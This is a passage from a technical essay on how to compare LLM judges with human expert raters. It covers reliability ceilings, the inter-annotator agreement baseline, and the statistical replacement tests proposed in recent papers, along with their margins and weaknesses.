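Rₖ = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

For three experts this is 1.47 / 1.98 = 0.74, and its square root is 0.86.

| Comparison | Formula | Correlation |
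|---|---|---|
| Two experts | R | 0.49 |
| Expert and the mean of three others | √(R × R₃) | 0.60 |
| Perfect judge and one expert | √R | 0.70 |
| Perfect judge and the mean of three experts | √R₃ | 0.86 |

The results for labels and scores are closely related. If the probability p that an expert says yes is 0.8 for half the items and 0.2 for the other half, two experts have a kappa of 0.36 with each other. The best judge has a kappa of 0.60 with either expert, which is the square root of 0.36. When some items are clearer than others, the best judge's kappa falls below the square root of the experts' kappa, so for yes-or-no labels that square root is an upper limit.

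Experts often agree with each other about as much as those in the worked example. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), the reliability of a single human rater was between 0.49 and 0.55 on three criteria. The study compared judges with the mean of its three raters, so the ceiling from the formula is 0.86 to 0.88.

The ceiling can be high even when individual raters barely agree. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how language models represent meaning, the correlation between two individual raters was as low as 0.245 in one condition. But the mean of eight ratings had a reliability of 0.72, so a perfect model could have reached a correlation of 0.85 with it. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which uses ratings of how safe a street looks in a photograph, calculates that the ceiling rises from 0.366 with one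 rating per image to 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty. The study had a median of five ratings per image and a ceiling of 0.737, so its model's correlation of 0.262 left much room for improvement.

Some researchers still leave out the square root. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares language models with a panel's average ratings, and sets the ceiling at the correlation between two independent panels of the same size. That correlation is the reliability of a panel's average, but a model without error could reach the square root of that reliability. If two panels correlated at 0.81, the correct ceiling would be 0.90.

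The word "ceiling" also has two meanings. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports both a "leave-one-out ceiling", the average correlation between one rater and the mean of the others, and a ceiling based on the ICC. The leave-one-out figure describes a typical rater, so a good model can exceed it. Uehara (2026) also uses the word in this sense in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*. About 80 trained raters scored recordings of people speaking English as a second language. Two raters correlated at 0.393 on average, and a single rater correlated with the consensus at 0.621. An automated scorer that combined measures of speech timing with a language model's judgment correlated with the consensus at 0.818, higher than 81% of the raters. Comparing 0.818 with 0.393 would greatly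 exaggerate the scorer's lead, because 0.393 measures agreement between two individuals. A perfect scorer could reach 0.99 because the average of 80 raters is so reliable, so 0.621 is not a limit either.

### How far the baseline understates the ceiling

The clearest worked figures come from essay grading. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) derives two reference points for grading programs that are tested against the mean of two human raters. The first is the ceiling, which is the score a perfect program would get. The second is the score of a program whose errors are as large as a single rater's, which is the right target for replacing one rater. Both use quadratic weighted kappa, which is close to a correlation when the program's scores have the same average and spread as the raters'.

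Uto first checked the ceiling on simulated essays whose true scores were known. With the largest rater errors, the two simulated raters agreed with each other at only 0.482, but the true scores agreed with the raters' mean at 0.797, close to the formula's estimate of 0.806. Uto then applied the formulas to two public collections of student essays, ASAP and ELLIPSE.

| Quadratic weighted kappa | ASAP, average of eight essay tasks | ELLIPSE, average of six traits |
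|---|---|---|
| Two human raters | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| Program as accurate as one rater, against the mean of two | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Perfect program, against the mean of two | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| Standard program based on BERT, an older language model | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger published program | 0.817 | 0.685 |

The BERT program seems to equal the human raters on ASAP and to beat them on ELLIPSE. But it only had to match an average, which is easier, and on both collections it scored lower than a single rater would have on that task. The stronger programs scored higher than a single rater would have, though their developers used slightly different set-ups, but they were still 11 to 13 points below the ceiling.

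### Errors that experts share

These derivations assume that experts make independent errors. If experts share a bias, they agree more often, and the formulas treat the bias as part of the true value.

Suppose again that two experts correlate at 0.49, but that only 0.36 of the variance in their scores reflects the quality of the answers and the other 0.13 reflects a shared preference for long answers. A judge that measured quality perfectly would correlate at 0.60 with one expert and 0.74 with the mean of three. A judge that also shared the experts' preference for length would reach 0.70 and 0.86. Adding experts cannot close this gap, because averaging doesn't remove an error they all make. With an unlimited panel, the judge that measured only quality would reach only 0.86, while the biased judge would reach 1.

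So 0.70 is still the highest correlation with one expert, but the judge that reaches it is not the most accurate one. Uto similarly warns that shared bias can put the real ceiling for an ideal program below the calculated one. A high expert baseline can therefore come from good judgment, a common bias or both, and we can't tell which from agreement figures alone.

### Systems that beat their annotators

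Boguslav and Cohen searched the literature for a source for the supposed limit, commissioned a second search from a professional service, and found none. The service then examined about 100 papers that reported both annotator agreement and a program's performance. Six of them, four on biomedical topics, described the 20 programs that scored higher than the agreement between their annotators. The median agreement between annotators was 0.75, and the programs' median score was 0.836.

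Some of these 20 cases are more convincing than others. The programs were mostly scored with F1, which combines the share of a program's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Annotator agreement is often measured with kappa, which is lower than F1 on many tasks because it subtracts chance agreement. A stronger case is a competition to extract the timing of events from clinical notes, where a few programs scored higher than the agreement between the annotators and the adjudicator who settled the final labels.

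Boguslav and Cohen also argue that the 20 cases are not random noise, because the programs' scores and the annotators' agreement were strongly correlated (0.807). This is weak evidence because they had selected only programs that scored above the annotators, which creates a correlation by itself. For example, pairs of unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 correlate at 0.5 if one keeps only the pairs in which the second number is larger.

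Simulations avoid these problems, and *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) reports a deliberately simple one. Each item had a single number x, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and two simulated annotators each said yes with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Both annotators labelled the same 100 test items. Each also labelled a separate half of 1,000 training items, and a standard statistical model, logistic regression, learned to predict the labels from these items. Richie and colleagues repeated this 100 times and compared the model with each annotator on the test items.

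The model's average F1 with an annotator was 0.67 (kappa 0.35), while the annotators' F1 with each other was 0.58 (kappa 0.16). Both F1 scores are within 0.01 of what the formulas for two labels predict. Averaged over the distribution of x, max(p, 1 − p), the predicted agreement between the model and an annotator, is 0.68, and p² + (1 − p)², the predicted agreement between two annotators, is 0.59. The model had learned which label was more likely for each item and always chose it, whereas the annotators sometimes gave the less likely one.

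The next experiment made the simulation more realistic by letting the annotators have different thresholds for saying yes, be more or less consistent, and use a second piece of information that the model never saw. In some runs the model also gave noisy answers. The model beat the annotators in 46 of the 54 combinations of these settings. Different thresholds increased its lead, because it learned a compromise between the two annotators that was closer to each of them than they were to each other.

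Missing information had the opposite effect. The model won every time when it had all the information, but lost in six of 18 combinations when the hidden information counted half as much as the visible information. If its answers were not noisy, it lost only when the annotators were highly consistent and had the same threshold. In that case, the annotators agreed partly because of information the model lacked.

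An LLM judge is more likely to be in this position than a model trained on the experts' labels, because it may lack the patient's history, the relevant local law or the unwritten standards of a profession. Richie and colleagues think that weak models of this kind helped sustain the belief in a limit, since most programs did score below their annotators. The belief also caused practical problems. In one of their examples, researchers built a new test of word similarity partly because programs had reached the annotators' level of agreement on older tests, although those tests could still have separated good programs from better ones.

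Errors in training labels also matter less than one might expect. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to read handwritten digits after replacing half of its training labels with random incorrect ones. Its error rate on correctly labelled test images rose from 1.01% to 2.29%, and to 8.23% when 80% of the training labels were wrong. This works only if the errors are random, because a network will learn a consistent error as if it were correct. Measuring the network's accuracy also requires correct test labels. If half of them had been wrong, a perfect network would have scored only 50%. Two annotators who each mislabelled half of the images at random would have agreed on about 28% of them.

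Some evidence seems to support a limit on how closely a judge can agree with experts. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) set out to show that annotators' agreement with each other is an approximate upper bound on a program's agreement with them. They had more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages labelled negative, neutral or positive, and trained programs on growing shares of the data. On Polish tweets, the program's alpha levelled off at 0.536 after 150,000 tweets, just below the annotators' 0.571. On English tweets, it reached 0.516 and was still rising, but remained below the annotators' 0.613.

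But on Bulgarian tweets the program reached 0.378 and the annotators only 0.367, and the German program was also ahead of its annotators. Mozetič and colleagues argue that agreement below 0.4 is too low to indicate how hard a task is. However, their program was also slightly ahead on tweets about the stock market, where the annotators' alpha was 0.438. A simpler explanation, based on the formulas, is that the ceiling for the Polish program was 0.76, the square root of 0.571, and the program may have stopped well short of it because of its own limitations. The programs were an older type that relied mainly on the words in a tweet.

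### Bounding accuracy when nobody knows the truth

A judge that agrees with experts more than they agree with each other is not necessarily right more often than they are. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows that agreement figures can sometimes show whether the judge is more accurate, even when nobody knows the correct labels. The method compares an upper bound on the experts' accuracy with a lower bound on the model's.

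The upper bound follows from the fact that two experts always agree when both are right. Their agreement is therefore at least as high as the probability that both are right. If one expert being right does not make another less likely to be right, that probability is at least the product of their accuracies. For equally accurate experts, this means

expert accuracy ≤ √(agreement between experts)

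If experts agree on 68% of items, their average accuracy can be at most 82.5%. For a panel, the formal bound also includes each expert's perfect agreement with themselves, which makes it looser when the panel is small.

The lower bound is the model's agreement with the experts' combined label. It holds if, on the items where the combined label is wrong, the model gives the right label at least as often as it gives any particular wrong one. In the example with p = 0.8, the best judge matches the majority label of three experts on 89.6% of items. This is above 82.5%, so the method would correctly show that the judge is more accurate than an average expert, provided the more common label is the right one.

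*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* applies the method to two established language tests. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the annotators' accuracy was at most 90.4% and the best model's was at least 91.9%. On a two-label test of sentiment in film reviews, the corresponding bounds were 96.0% and 97.1%. The confidence score for the best model was 0.9999 on SNLI, which has 10,000 test items, but only 0.62 on the film reviews, which have 1,821. On a five-label version of the film review test, the best model scored 59.1%, which was too low to support any conclusion.

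The method's main weakness for LLM judges is the assumption behind the lower bound. The assumption held when Xu and colleagues tested it on two simple tasks with known answers, in which crowd workers named the most common colour or shape in an image. But a language model learns from human writing and may repeat the mistakes that experts make. If a judge copied the majority on every item, the method would rate it 100% accurate, even if the majority was wrong on one item in ten. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumption on a small set of items with known answers where possible. For qualities such as how soothing a reply is, there may be no correct answer apart from people's reactions, and the method does not apply.

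### An expert's agreement with their own earlier ratings

Experts also disagree with themselves. *Self-agreement* is how closely an expert's ratings match the same expert's later ratings of the same items. It helps show why two experts disagree. If experts are consistent with themselves but not with each other, they probably hold different views or apply different standards. If they are no more consistent with themselves than with each other, the disagreement is mostly noise.

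Guan and colleagues report how often doctors agreed with each other and with themselves when grading eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. On a five-grade scale, two doctors agreed on 55.4% of images, and a doctor agreed with their own earlier grade on 70.7%. Much of the disagreement between doctors therefore comes from each doctor's own inconsistency, but some comes from lasting differences between them.

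In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), people sorted camera images into visibility classes. The annotator who supplied the reference labels relabelled 232 images after about three months and gave 46% of them exactly the same label. Pairs of different people agreed on 47% of a separate set of images, so different opinions about visibility explain little of the disagreement. The annotator was much more consistent about whether visibility was good or poor, keeping 89% of those labels among the 161 images that received a visibility class both times. A judge's exact match rate with this annotator would therefore mean very little, but its agreement on good versus poor visibility would be informative.

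Self-agreement can also identify unreliable raters. One annotator, whose self-agreement was only 0.244, labeled nearly all the Spanish tweets that Mozetič and colleagues collected. Based on 17 datasets, they recommend, as a rule of thumb, a minimum alpha of 0.6 for self-agreement and 0.4 for agreement between annotators.

A model can also agree with an annotator more than the annotator agrees with themselves. Richie and colleagues point out that their first simulation gave both annotators the same rule, so it also describes one annotator who labels the test items twice. The model's agreement with that annotator was higher than the agreement between the annotator's two sets of labels.

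When a study uses only one expert as its reference, however, the expert's agreement with their own earlier scores helps to estimate the highest agreement a judge could reach. Suppose an expert's scores correlate at 0.70 with their own earlier scores and at 0.49 with a colleague's. Then 49% of the variance in the scores is common to both experts, 21% reflects the expert's stable personal view, and 30% is inconsistency. A judge that captured only the common view could reach a correlation of 0.70 with this expert. A judge trained to copy the expert's personal view as well could reach √0.70, or about 0.84, without predicting other experts' scores any better.

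### What a score above or below the baseline means

The baseline predicts how a judge will score, although it is not a limit. In the first simulation by Richie and colleagues, the annotators' agreement correlated at 0.48 with the model's. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a similar pattern after language models repeated the labelling from 14 published studies. In the seven studies where people agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model agreed with people at 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, people's average alpha was only 0.28, and the same models agreed with people at 0.29 to 0.44. Agreement of 0.44 would therefore be a poor result for a judge on the first group of tasks but a good one on the second.

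If a judge agrees with experts less than they agree with each other, the experts' inconsistency cannot explain the difference, because it lowers both levels of agreement. The judge may lack information, use different criteria or give unstable answers.

A judge above the baseline is harder to interpret. It may be closer than a typical expert to the experts' shared view, or it may just be more consistent. Suppose two experts correlate at 0.49 and differ only through random error, so each correlates at 0.70 with their shared view. Suppose also that a judge gives an answer the same score every time, but its scores correlate at only 0.75 with that view. Its correlation with one expert is 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.53, which is above the baseline. Yet the judge has a systematic error that the experts do not, such as a preference for confident answers. Running it again would not remove the error, and a developer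 who used it to improve a chatbot could inadvertently train the chatbot to sound confident.

Comparing the judge with an average of experts can test whether its lead over individual experts comes from consistency. The mean of two experts would correlate at 0.57 with a third, higher than the judge's 0.53. A judge that beats individual experts but not the average of two probably leads because it is more consistent. If it also beats the average of several experts, it is tracking their shared view well, including any bias they have in common.

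## Statistical tests for replacing an expert with a judge

In 1976 George Williams proposed a simple way to compare one rater with a group. *Williams's index* divides the rater's average agreement with the members of the group by the members' average agreement with each other. For a judge and a panel of experts, this is

Williams's index = judge–expert agreement / expert baseline

An index of 1 means the judge agrees with the experts as often as they agree with each other. In the dietitians' table, the judge matched the experts in 11 of 18 comparisons and the experts matched each other in 12 of 18, so the index is 0.92.

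The index alone doesn't show whether the judge is really worse than an expert. Dropping item 3, where the judge contradicted all three dietitians, raises the index to 1.22, while dropping item 4 instead lowers it to 0.82. Six items are too few, but real studies often have only 50 or 100, and the ratio's numerator and denominator are both still uncertain at that size.

The judge's agreement with the experts and the experts' agreement with each other come from the same items and the same experts. An easy item raises both figures and a careless expert lowers both, so much of the error cancels when we subtract one from the other. Checking whether their separate confidence intervals overlap ignores this. Suppose each figure has a standard error of 4 points and the two errors correlate at 0.75. The difference then has a standard error of 2.8 points. If we treated the figures as independent, we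 would calculate 5.7 points, and a real gap of 6 points would look like noise.

Another mistake in small studies is to conclude that the judge is as good as an expert because the test found no significant difference between them. With few enough items, almost any judge would meet that standard. A *non-inferiority test* instead starts by assuming that the judge is worse than an expert by at least a margin fixed in advance. The judge passes only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption.

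### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a non-inferiority test that needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one expert.
2. On each item, score the judge by the share of the remaining experts whose label it matches, and score the left-out expert in the same way. For numerical ratings, use the root mean square distance from the remaining experts' ratings, where smaller is better.
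3. Credit whichever of the two scores better on that item, and credit both if they tie. The judge's share of credited items is its *advantage probability* over that expert, and the expert has a corresponding share.
4. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the expert's share minus a margin, ε. The margin lets the judge be slightly worse because it is much cheaper.
5. Repeat this for every expert and correct for the number of tests.
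6. Calculate the *winning rate*, which is the share of experts against whom the judge passed. The judge passes overall if this is at least 0.5.

Suppose that Experts A, B and C label an item 1, 1 and 0, and the judge labels it 1.

| Expert left out | Labels of the other two | Judge's score | Left-out expert's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (label 1) | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| B (label 1) | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
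| C (label 0) | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | Judge wins |

The judge earns credit against all three experts, while A and B earn credit against the judge and C does not.

Ties cancel out when we subtract the judge's share from the expert's. Let d be the share of items on which the expert wins outright, minus the share on which the judge does. The test statistic is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

where n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the item results (1 if the expert wins, 0 for a tie and −1 if the judge wins). The judge needs a clearly negative t. If the expert wins 15 of 100 items, the judge wins 12 and they tie on 73, then d is 0.03 and s is 0.52. With ε = 0.2, t is −3.3 and the judge passes easily. With ε = 0.1, t is −1.3 and it fails. Calderon and colleagues recommend a different test, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, if there are fewer than 30 items.

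Testing the judge against several experts gives it several chances to pass by luck. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure corrects for this by setting stricter thresholds than the usual 0.05. With three experts, it ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027 respectively. The judge beats every expert up to and including the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. It needs to beat at least two of the three to pass overall.

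To rank several judges, Calderon and colleagues average the advantage probability over all experts. This figure includes ties, so a value of 0.77 means that, on average, the judge matches or beats an expert on 77% of items. LEXam and BenGER have since applied this kind of test to grading law exams.

### Why a judge that predicts the consensus wins

Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always gave the panel's majority label would do at least as well as every expert on every item. It would tie with a left-out expert who gave the majority label and score higher than one who gave a different label, because leaving that expert out removes a vote from the expert's label but none from the majority's. For numerical ratings, a judge that always gave the panel's mean would have the same advantage, because the mean has the smallest total squared distance from the panel's ratings. Either judge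 would have an average advantage probability of 1, even on items where the experts disagree.

A real judge cannot see the votes, but it can benefit from predicting them. In the earlier example where each expert has an 80% chance of giving the more common label, the best possible judge would win outright against any one member of a panel of three on 12.8% of items and lose on 0.8%. With enough items, it would pass the test even with ε = 0. The same advantage lets a judge exceed the expert baseline.

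### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets with human labels. They set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The table shows how many models passed when the prompt contained no worked examples. Two models could not process images, so they tested only the other four on the two image tasks.

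| Dataset | Task | Raters | ε | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTeen | Assess emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | Compare chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| SummEval | Rate summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing | Answer questions about climate news | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| 10K Prompts | Rate the quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
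| Lesion | Describe images of skin lesions | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| WAX | Classify links between words | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Identify sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S | Infer the star rating of a review | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| KiloGram | Describe abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

The models passed in 25 of 56 cases. They did worse where the raters were experts, passing in 2 of 18 cases despite the generous margin, compared with 23 of 38 elsewhere. The tasks also differ, so expertise may not fully explain the gap. Adding four worked examples to the prompt helped two models pass on SummEval, but no model passed on MT-Bench with any prompt.

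The MT-Bench result is surprising because GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68% of items, while two human raters agreed on 66%. But a typical item had only two ratings, so leaving one rater out left only one to compare against, and each rater had rated only 82 items on average. A failed test means the data didn't show the judge to be good enough, not that the judge is worse than an expert.

Results also varied within datasets. In the skin lesion dataset, all four models passed the test for questions about colour, but none passed it for whether the border was irregular. A judge that passed for the five features combined could therefore still be a poor substitute for a person on one of them.

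A more serious problem appeared on SummEval, where the experts gave 89% of summaries a 5 for consistency with the original article. Mistral 7B gave 97% of them a 5 and beat all three experts on this quality, although its scores correlated at only 0.10 with theirs. The other models varied their scores more, and most failed. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always answered 5 would pass, because it would tie with the experts on at least 89% of items. To correct this, they weight each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is, so that every label counts equally.

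### How much worse the margin lets a judge be

With three experts and yes-or-no labels, a judge loses to an expert only on items where it contradicts all three experts. It wins only on items where the other two experts both disagree with that expert and the judge agrees with those two. All other items are ties, including those where the judge sides with a lone dissenter, so the judge can't lose on an item that divides the experts. Its d against an expert is the share of items it loses minus the share it wins.

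If three experts agree on all 100 items, a judge can contradict them on up to 13 items and still pass with ε = 0.2, but on only 5 with ε = 0.1. The judge in the earlier example that called every answer acceptable would contradict the panel on 10 items, so it would pass at ε = 0.2, the margin recommended for experts. It would fail the weighted version of the test, because the 10 unacceptable answers would count for as much as the 90 acceptable ones, raising d from 0.1 to 0.5.

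A fixed margin is even more lenient when experts disagree. Suppose again that each expert has an 80% chance of giving the more common label. A judge as good as an expert has a d of 0, and one that tosses a coin has a d of 0.18. That is inside a margin of 0.2, so the coin-tossing judge would pass given several thousand items. To pass with a margin of 0.1, a judge would have to give the more common label on at least 63% of items. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend a margin below 0.1 when agreement between raters is low, and ask researchers to report that agreement alongside the result.

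Calderon and colleagues recommend the widest margin (ε = 0.2) for experts because experts are expensive and usually reliable. But the cost of hiring a dietitian is a poor measure of the harm that a wrong verdict on dietary advice could do. They say researchers should also consider the consequences of mistakes, and in a field such as medicine these are a good reason to choose a margin below 0.2. Researchers should also choose the margin before they see the results. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with ε above 0.3, and nearly every model failed with ε below 0.05, so a researcher who chose the margin afterwards could get almost any result.

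The margin also determines how many items a study needs. For an 80% chance of passing against one expert at the 5% level, before the correction for multiple tests, the number is roughly

n = 6.2 × s² / (ε − d)²

If the judge and the expert are equally good and each wins 15% of the items, this gives about 46 items with ε = 0.2 and 186 with ε = 0.1. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items. The increase is smaller if the judge is better than the expert, which may be why Calderon and colleagues found that their best models typically needed only about twice as many items at 0.1 as at 0.2.

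### Swapping one expert's label for the judge's

The alternative annotator test compares the judge with named individuals, each of whom must have rated enough of the items. Many datasets don't allow this, because different people rated different items or the data don't show who rated what. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, drop the requirement. The team includes all three authors of the earlier test. Their method, AltRA-Test, measures what happens to the agreement within a panel when the judge takes one person's place:

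1. Draw a random sample of items with replacement, as many as in the original set.
2. For each item, draw k of its human labels, usually three.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for these human panels.
4. Replace one random label in each panel with the judge's label, and calculate alpha again.
5. Add the margin to the change in alpha.
6. Repeat this several hundred times. The judge passes if the fifth percentile of the results is above zero.

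The margin grows with the disagreement between the experts:

margin = c × (kc / k) × (1 − human alpha)

Here c is the largest proportional increase in disagreement that researchers will accept, and kc is the panel size for which they chose c. Omar and colleagues recommend c = 0.1, which they calibrated on panels of three. If human alpha is 0.6, disagreement is 0.4. The margin for a panel of three is then 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha can fall to 0.56. In a panel of six, each label has half the weight, so the margin is 0.02.

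A loss of 0.04 in the panel's alpha corresponds to a larger gap between the judge and the experts. A panel of three contains three pairs of labels, and swapping one label changes only two of them. As long as the judge uses each label as often as the experts do,

change in panel alpha = (2 / k) × (judge–expert alpha − human alpha)

In the example, the judge's own alpha with an expert could be as low as 0.54, compared with an expert baseline of 0.60. More generally, the recommended setting allows judge–expert agreement to fall below the expert baseline by 15% of the distance between that baseline and 1. This allowance is 0.015 when experts agree at 0.9 and 0.12 when they agree at 0.2.

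The same formula implies that a judge whose labels are unrelated to the items could pass if human alpha were below about 0.13. Omar and colleagues got a similar result in simulations with 200 items. A judge that gave random labels never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but passed in 62% to 92% of runs when human alpha was below 0.05. They therefore advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2.

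Their main simulations used items with known correct labels and varied the error rates of the simulated people and judge. With 200 items, judges that were more accurate than the people passed 98% of the time, and less accurate ones about 1%. With 100 items, the better judges passed 88% of the time. When both tests were set to the same low rate of wrong acceptances, AltRA-Test accepted more of the better judges than the alternative annotator test did. When questions had only two possible labels, the better judges passed only 82% of the time, even with 200 items. A study of pass-or-fail verdicts therefore needs more than the roughly 100 items that Omar and colleagues recommend in general.

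They then tried the test on 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every format, which left 201 pairs of a model and a dataset. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the model passed in 71 pairs (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each pair, it passed in 95 (47%). The higher figure is somewhat inflated, because trying several prompts on the same items gives a model several chances to pass by luck.

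The results depended more on the task than on the model. Every text model passed at inferring star ratings from restaurant reviews, but none passed at rating how persuasive an argument was or how lonely the writer of a text seemed. People agreed very well about loneliness, with an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one of them with a model lowered alpha to 0.69 at best, even with the most favourable prompt. The model's label raised the panel's alpha in 49 of the 71 passes and lowered it by an amount within the margin in 12. Four models kept alpha at or above the human level but still failed because the result was too uncertain.

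One dataset, made up of small photographs of ordinary things such as cats and trucks, allowed a check against correct answers. People label these photographs correctly 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least this accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for expert judgments, because professionals can share mistaken beliefs about their field, which people rarely do about everyday objects.

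The two tests often disagree. Omar and colleagues could apply both to 94 pairs of a model and a dataset, using a margin of 0.1 for the older alternative annotator test. AltRA-Test accepted 44 pairs and the older test accepted 42, but they agreed on only 68 (Cohen's kappa of about 0.44). On a set of short conversations labelled for irony, AltRA-Test accepted nine of the 11 models and the older test accepted none. Without correct labels, we can't tell which test was right.

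### Tests of whether a judge blends in

Some researchers test whether the judge is distinguishable from a person, rather than whether it is good enough. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, describe their method as a version of the Turing test for labelling tasks. In what Omar and colleagues call the Statistical Turing Test, the judge replaces each member of a human panel in turn. Researchers compare the average alpha of these mixed panels with the alpha of the all-human panel, and resample the items to measure uncertainty. Two one-sided tests then check that the mixed panels' average alpha is neither much lower nor much higher.

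A judge that raises agreement by more than the margin therefore fails an equivalence test. This makes sense for a study of how people differ, where labels that are too consistent would misrepresent them. It makes less sense when the goal is the best available verdict, because the best possible judge agrees with experts more than they agree with each other, and a test with a narrow margin would reject it.

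The margin is the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people who label the same items, multiplied by a factor that researchers choose. This ties the margin to human variation, but the difference can be close to zero by chance, and then hardly any judge could pass. Omar and colleagues also report that the original paper gives several values for the factor without recommending one.

Only one of their 20 datasets met the requirements of all the tests. It contains 350 conversations with chatbots, which 123 people rated for safety with an alpha of 0.20. The same 11 models, each with its best prompt, fared very differently:

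| Test | What the judge must do | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative annotator test, ε = 0.1 | Match the other raters about as well as at least half of the individual raters do | 9 of 11 |
| AltRA-Test, c = 0.1 | Not lower the panel's alpha by more than the margin | 4 of 11 |
| Statistical Turing Test, one-sided version | Not lower the panel's alpha by more than the margin | 3 of 11 |
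| Statistical Turing Test | Neither lower nor raise it by more than the margin | 2 of 11 |

Gemma 3 12B, which tended to raise the panel's agreement, passed the one-sided version of the Statistical Turing Test but not the full test. A claim that a judge "passed a replacement test" therefore means little without the name of the test and its margin.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, also look for judges that resemble people, but with a simpler rule. They asked 54 models to score answers to 1,994 questions by comparing them with reference answers, a task that three human annotators also did. The average kappa between two annotators was 0.801. A model first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, which 36 models achieved. Han and colleagues then calculated

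z = (judge's average kappa with the annotators − average kappa between annotators) / spread of the kappas between annotators

A judge counted as "human-like" if its z was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it was above 1. Twenty-three judges were human-like and four were super-consistent. Another nine met the correlation requirement, but their kappas were too low to count as human-like.

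This rule uses z-scores, but it is not a significance test. The spread comes from only three kappas, one for each pair of annotators. It measures how much the pairs differ rather than how much a kappa would change with another sample of questions. Rating more questions would therefore not narrow the "human-like" range, but one careless annotator could make it much wider. The published z-scores also don't quite fit the stated baseline. Llama 3.1 70B has a kappa of 0.798, just below the baseline of 0.801, but a z-score of +0.61, which implies that the calculation used a lower human average of about 0.78.

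The four super-consistent judges had kappas of 0.804 to 0.813, at most 0.012 above the human baseline. That difference is roughly the standard error of a single kappa with this many questions. Han and colleagues suggest that such judges may be more reliable than people, or may miss the subtleties over which people disagree. The scores give little reason to believe either explanation. The square-root rule implies that a judge without errors could reach a kappa of roughly 0.89 with these annotators, so a judge slightly above 0.80 is not unusually consistent.

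### Errors that a passing judge can still make

All of these tests use the experts' labels as the standard. If three dietitians and a judge all accept the same outdated advice, the alternative annotator test records a tie. A better judge that rejected the advice would lose to all three. Omar and colleagues say that their test cannot detect errors the model shares with people. Passing therefore shows only that a judge reproduces what these experts have in common.

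Calderon and colleagues show in simulations that a judge can also pass the test because the human raters are poor, and they warn that researchers could choose such raters on purpose. When only one real expert is available, they suggest testing whether the judge matches that expert better than non-experts do, though the result then depends on how good the non-experts are.

Rare but serious errors barely affect the result. If one answer in 100 contains dangerous advice, a random sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing none. If the sample contains one and the judge misses it, d changes by 0.01, a twentieth of the margin for experts. Testing for such errors requires a separate set of dangerous answers. To show with 95% confidence that a judge misses fewer than 5% of them, researchers need at least 59 dangerous answers and no misses.

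A pass also applies only to the kind of items in the sample. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each field separately and correcting for the total number of comparisons, so five fields with three experts each would count as 15 tests. A pass across all raters may also not hold within each group of raters. On the chatbot safety conversations, four models passed AltRA-Test when the panels came from all 123 people. Only Gemma 3 12B also passed within each of 13 demographic groups, while the other three failed among Latinx raters. They failed narrowly, and with so many tests some failures could be due to chance. Still, a developer who needed the judge to reflect that group's views could not rely on the overall pass.

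Finally, these tests justify replacing only one expert, but most developers want to replace more. In AltRA-Test, two of the three labels in each mixed panel still come from people. If the same judge replaced all three people, the labels could agree perfectly without being any more accurate, and developers could no longer use human disagreement to identify difficult items.

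## Head-to-head studies in health

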